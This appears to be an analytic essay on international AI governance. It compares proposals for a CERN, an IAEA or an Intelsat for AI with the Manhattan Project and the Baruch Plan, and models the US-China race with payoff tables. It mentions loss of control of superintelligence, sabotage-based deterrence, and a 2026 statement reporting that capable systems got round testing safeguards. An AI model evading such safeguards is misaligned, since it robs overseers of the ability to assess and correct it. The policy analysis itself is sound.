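In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German nuclear physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. German physicists never built a reactor that sustained a chain reaction, which Fermi's team had done in 1942.

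The Manhattan Project continued even though Germany had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos after learning this, and is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory never worked harder than between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Groves's superiors had discussed a Japanese fleet as a possible target as early as May 1943. Rotblat recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

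An AI project could outlast its justification in the same way. If American intelligence found that China was not racing, the project would still have a budget, a large staff and officials who had promised results, and someone could cite another rival as a reason to continue.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its most influential scientist, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The committee thought inspecting national plants would not be enough, because a government could switch them from power to bombs. But if a government seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would have clear warning.

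Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and work out controls afterward. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the Americans exploded another bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

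The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days before the vote, so perhaps no American offer could have succeeded by then.

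Neither government was willing to go first, and an agreement on AI would face the same problem. Such an agreement might be somewhat easier to reach before either country has a monopoly to give up.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens a CERN for AI to the Baruch Plan. The comparison closely fits MAGIC, which would forbid similar work elsewhere, but not EFAI, which would let everyone else continue.

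### Who belonged to CERN

CERN's founders included neutral countries and communist Yugoslavia, but neither superpower. Most members were already allies, and France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries had begun to pool their coal and steel in 1952. In March 1956 the Soviet bloc set up its own shared laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, with China among the founders, so European physics had an international laboratory on each side of the Cold War.

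In 1967, during the Cold War, CERN agreed to work with Soviet physicists at a new accelerator in Serpukhov. It ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, but kept its agreement with the international laboratory in Dubna, Russia. Political relations have mostly determined who could work at CERN, and there is less evidence that CERN improved those relations.

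CERN is a good precedent for a laboratory shared by European countries, but including the United States and China would go beyond anything CERN's founders tried.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before rejecting it. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Companies or governments can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not could dominate them.
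3. A country's security and prosperity therefore depend on who gets there first.
4. A rival is racing already, or probably will.

The greatest fear is that an authoritarian government would win and stay in power for good. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to obey. A government whose AI did their work could watch everyone and would have much less to fear from a mutiny. If that is right, a democracy might reasonably accept a substantial risk of disaster to keep such a government from winning.

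Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also oppose racing, but they give an example of why a government might choose it. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they would build it, since that is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, so officials would have to ask whether they could get such an agreement.

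Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down does little for safety, because researchers need advanced models both to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also achieve little if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails.

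### Katzke and Futerman's objection

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the country ahead.

A nuclear-armed rival such as China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished if it expected to lose its deterrent. Three things could prevent such an attack, but none is promising. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its data centres would be very hard to conceal. Or China might think it could still win, in which case the race would be close and the Americans would have no lead that would give them time for safety work. Better security would not solve the problem, since a rival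 that could not steal the technology would have more reason to attack.

The conditions that would make an American advantage decisive would also make losing control of the AI more likely. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very fast, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress. Researchers would then have little time to develop new methods of control. And if the Americans did keep control, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat any foreign army could also use it to defeat their opponents at home.

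This argument is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who accepts both premises. It is weaker against someone who wants the United States to stay somewhat ahead in AI, as the country does in other technologies. Katzke and Futerman treat that as a different policy, which need not involve a race to superintelligence.

Some researchers conclude that the two countries are in a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but would race if the other raced. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each does better by racing whatever the other does. The difference matters for treaties because in a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other to comply.

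In one illustrative example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. Imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. But these payoffs are assumed, not measured, and with less favourable ones a country would need much more confidence in its rival.

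### A payoff table for two countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off. Two countries each choose either to race or to pause and put safety first. A country scores 1 if it wins safely. In the harshest version, which the table below uses, it scores 0 if its rival wins safely. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that everyone loses control of the AI, in which case each country scores −*C*, where *C* is how much worse losing control is than losing to the rival.

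When two countries are equally capable and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, a country that races beats one that pauses about 82% of the time. If *C* is 1, the expected payoff from racing alone is therefore 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1) = 0.57. The same method gives the other payoffs.

| One country | Its rival | Payoff to the first if *C* = 1 | If *C* = 5 | If *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
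| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma: racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if both paused. When *C* is 5, it is a trust dilemma, in which each country does best by matching its rival. When *C* is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races. The first case changes to the second when *C* is about 1.6, and the second changes to the third when *C* is about 8.9.

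The best choice depends on how much worse it would be to lose control of AI than to lose the race to the other country. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad sets *C* at zero and races, while someone who thinks people could eventually recover from foreign domination, but not from extinction, might set *C* far above ten.

Between the two switching points, a country's choice also depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. It should pause if it puts that chance above about 20% when *C* is 5, or above about 79% when *C* is 2. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about imperfect inspections therefore depends on both governments regarding loss of control as far worse than defeat.

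The switching points fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser of the race keeps 30% of the value of winning. Greater uncertainty about who would win also favours pausing. If *C* is 2 or 3 and one country has a large lead, so that it would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, that country does best to pause. Its rival would still race, because cutting corners would be its only real chance of winning. Aschenbrenner hopes that an American lead would leave time for safety. In this example it would, but China would still have a reason to take risks.

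Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma in a different way. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff when both countries race, because of the danger. Racing is still the better choice for each country until they also lower the payoff for racing alone, on the grounds that a small lead may not let a country dominate others. Raising the payoff for mutual restraint then completes the shift to a trust dilemma. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger alone is enough to produce one, because a country that races alone can also lose control. That seems more realistic, since a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe.

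The model treats the race as a single decision, whereas real governments could watch each other and change course. It also assumes that a pause is temporary and that someone eventually wins safely, so it is of little use for assessing a permanent ban. The 15% risk is the paper's interpretation of expert surveys that asked about several kinds of disaster.

Leaders' beliefs about *C* matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues think that leaders increasingly fear losing control, and cite polls, open letters and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Trump was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

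### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to stop an American Manhattan Project before it succeeds. They think its supporters wrongly assume that China would accept either permanent inferiority or the risk of extinction. In their view, a state would respond to a rival's attempt at superintelligence with espionage and covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. If every major power knew this, none would try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

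States have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme. In February 1943, when Britain and Germany were already at war, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked the plant at Vemork that was supplying Germany with heavy water. In peacetime, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its bomb. The United States held back even though China was much weaker and was building an actual weapon, so a country might also hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centre.

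Rendall and colleagues share this doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close, and would find it hard to justify a war over seemingly harmless computing. They add that leaders might still risk war if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could gain time but might be unstable. Better chips and methods would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make tempting targets. If projects became secure against hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A government might also misread its rival's actions, and a mistaken attack could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

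Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into a lasting advantage. They think governments would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the practical task is to make the situation more stable. This is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than that sabotage would reliably prevent superintelligence.

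### Whether there is a race to win

Rendall and colleagues warn that by racing, the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of AI. Even if nobody attacked a data centre, a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave commanders less time to think. Governments would also find it harder to judge each other's strength, because they can count missiles but cannot learn what an AI can do by counting data centres. Two countries might therefore both expect to win the same war.

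They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public conduct that clearly suggests such a goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher they cite, concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

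The evidence is mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Alibaba is a company, but the Chinese government could take over its work, as Aschenbrenner expects the American government to do with American companies. Public conduct also reveals little about secret plans. American officials misjudged Germany for more than two years because they could not see into its laboratories.

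Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country can be certain its rival will race, and that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely. This puts the burden of proof on people who want to start a race. The two authors do not say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to, so their argument gives little guidance to a government that has good evidence that its rival is racing.

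### Who would join a shared laboratory

A recent case showed European governments that access to AI models in Europe can depend on American decisions. Members of the Dutch parliament asked about reports that Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for non-US citizens on 12 June 2026, after an American export-control decision. *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (Aerdts, 2026) confirmed that Dutch and European users had abruptly lost access because of a domestic American decision, and added that all other users had lost it too.

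Four days after the cut-off, Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* that the Netherlands help lead European efforts to create the conditions for frontier models. They argued that access to AI should not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. In a text that the Dutch government (2026) published in September, France and the Netherlands said they wanted to "double down" on European action on developing and accessing frontier models.

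These governments want an alternative to American models, so a successful European laboratory would add a competitor. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more competitors, there would be fewer situations in which a pause makes sense for each competitor. EFAI is probably too small to affect the race much, but if a European laboratory caught up with the American companies, any agreement would have to include it too.

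The United States has less reason to share. It would give up part of its companies' lead and gain mainly money, electricity and goodwill. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that advanced chip factories need, but the United States can already buy the chips. China would gain more from joining, because it would get access to American methods and perhaps American chips. For the same reason, American officials would be reluctant to let it in.

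Both countries would benefit if AI stayed under human control everywhere, but a joint laboratory would not guarantee that. If each government kept its own project, its scientists could use what they learned at the joint laboratory in that project. The laboratory would restrain the two countries only if they also stopped or limited their other work, as under the MAGIC proposal. Enforcing such a limit would require inspections, and if the inspections were good enough, the countries could limit their work without a joint laboratory.

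Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres and no army or economy would depend on it until it succeeded. This argument was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. Companies train their next models with chips that can also serve customers, and those customers already include hospitals and armed forces. Superintelligence may come from a series of commercial models, each a little more capable than the last, rather than from a separate project that could be inspected.

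Joint safety research is a more modest option. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if other attempts at cooperation fail, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums. A country could also publish its safety methods without waiting for an agreement.

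### Intelsat

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have proposed Intelsat, the satellite consortium, as a better model than CERN for an international AGI project. Eleven countries set it up in 1964, and members voted according to how much they invested. The American company Comsat managed the network and began with about 61% of the shares.

This arrangement gave the United States a reason to join that CERN's rule of one vote per member would not have given. It was also quick to set up, because the members started under interim agreements. By the time a permanent treaty came into force in 1973, the network covered the world. The treaty capped any member's vote at 40%. An American government might accept a similar bargain on AI, in which it led at first and allies gained influence as they invested. Allies would have to trust it to give up control on schedule, when the technology might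 be far more valuable than at the start.

Intelsat also tried to limit competition by requiring members to consult it before setting up a separate international satellite system, so that the new system would not do it serious economic harm. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. An Intelsat for AI might therefore unite American allies without restraining China, which might see it as a larger American project.

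Satellites were also easier to share than AGI would be, because every new member gave the others another country to call. A country that already had AGI would gain much less by sharing it with one more partner, and might lose a military advantage.

### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests building on national rules. His four-part proposal uses access to advanced chips to persuade companies and countries to join.

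| Institution | Nuclear model | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Safety rules for nuclear plants | Require risk assessments before large training runs, stronger security, audits of data centres and approval before release |
| International AI Agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Share research and benefits, agree safeguards and check that national regulators apply them |
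| Secure Chips Agreement | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips |
| Allied public-private partnership | None | Carry out frontier training at secure sites run by the United States, its allies and companies |

The first three institutions resemble the system that followed the Baruch Plan's failure. Countries had not agreed on joint ownership of nuclear facilities, but in 1957 they founded the IAEA to inspect sites that governments continued to own. The NPT, which came into force in 1970, let five countries keep their bombs while the other members promised not to build any. North Korea later left the treaty and tested a bomb, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

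Chips may be even easier to control than nuclear materials. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the international list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Regulators could give every chip an identity number, record its owners and make random checks. But China is developing its own chips, and as they improve, the country will have less reason to accept inspections in return for foreign chips.

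Belfield's allied partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if that went well, absorb the remaining Western projects and eventually negotiate with adversaries. He expects it to be safer and less hostile than a purely national project. But this order risks making China suspicious, because China would watch its rivals combine for years before anyone offered it an agreement. Negotiating earlier might avoid some of that suspicion.

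Belfield wrote in September 2024 that governments had already taken the first steps, including Biden's order on reporting large training runs. Trump revoked that order four months later. Belfield also recognises that his scheme, like MAGIC's limit on training runs, depends on computing power continuing to drive progress.

### What governments asked for in 2026

Governments that want international action on AI have mostly asked for oversight. In July 2026, all United Nations members met for the first time specifically to discuss AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

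In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that capable systems have recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, summarises its three requests:

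- Companies should have their models tested before release, with qualified outside experts getting enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to expert evaluation.
- UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call countries together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

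Such a body would resemble the IAEA much more than CERN, since it would check models built by others and would not need to build its own. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands signed the statement and later helped found EFAI, so they evidently see oversight and a shared laboratory as separate tasks.

The signatories also included Canada, Australia, Norway, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States and China, the signatories could set conditions for selling models in their own markets but could not inspect most of the laboratories where companies develop them.

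France then backed a separate text in November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its supporters say in the version on the Dutch government's site, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which requires a joint laboratory.

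The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact has a better chance than the September statement of reaching the countries that matter most. American and Chinese leaders could endorse human control in general terms without changing what their companies do, but they would find it much harder to accept independent checks that revealed each country's progress to the other.
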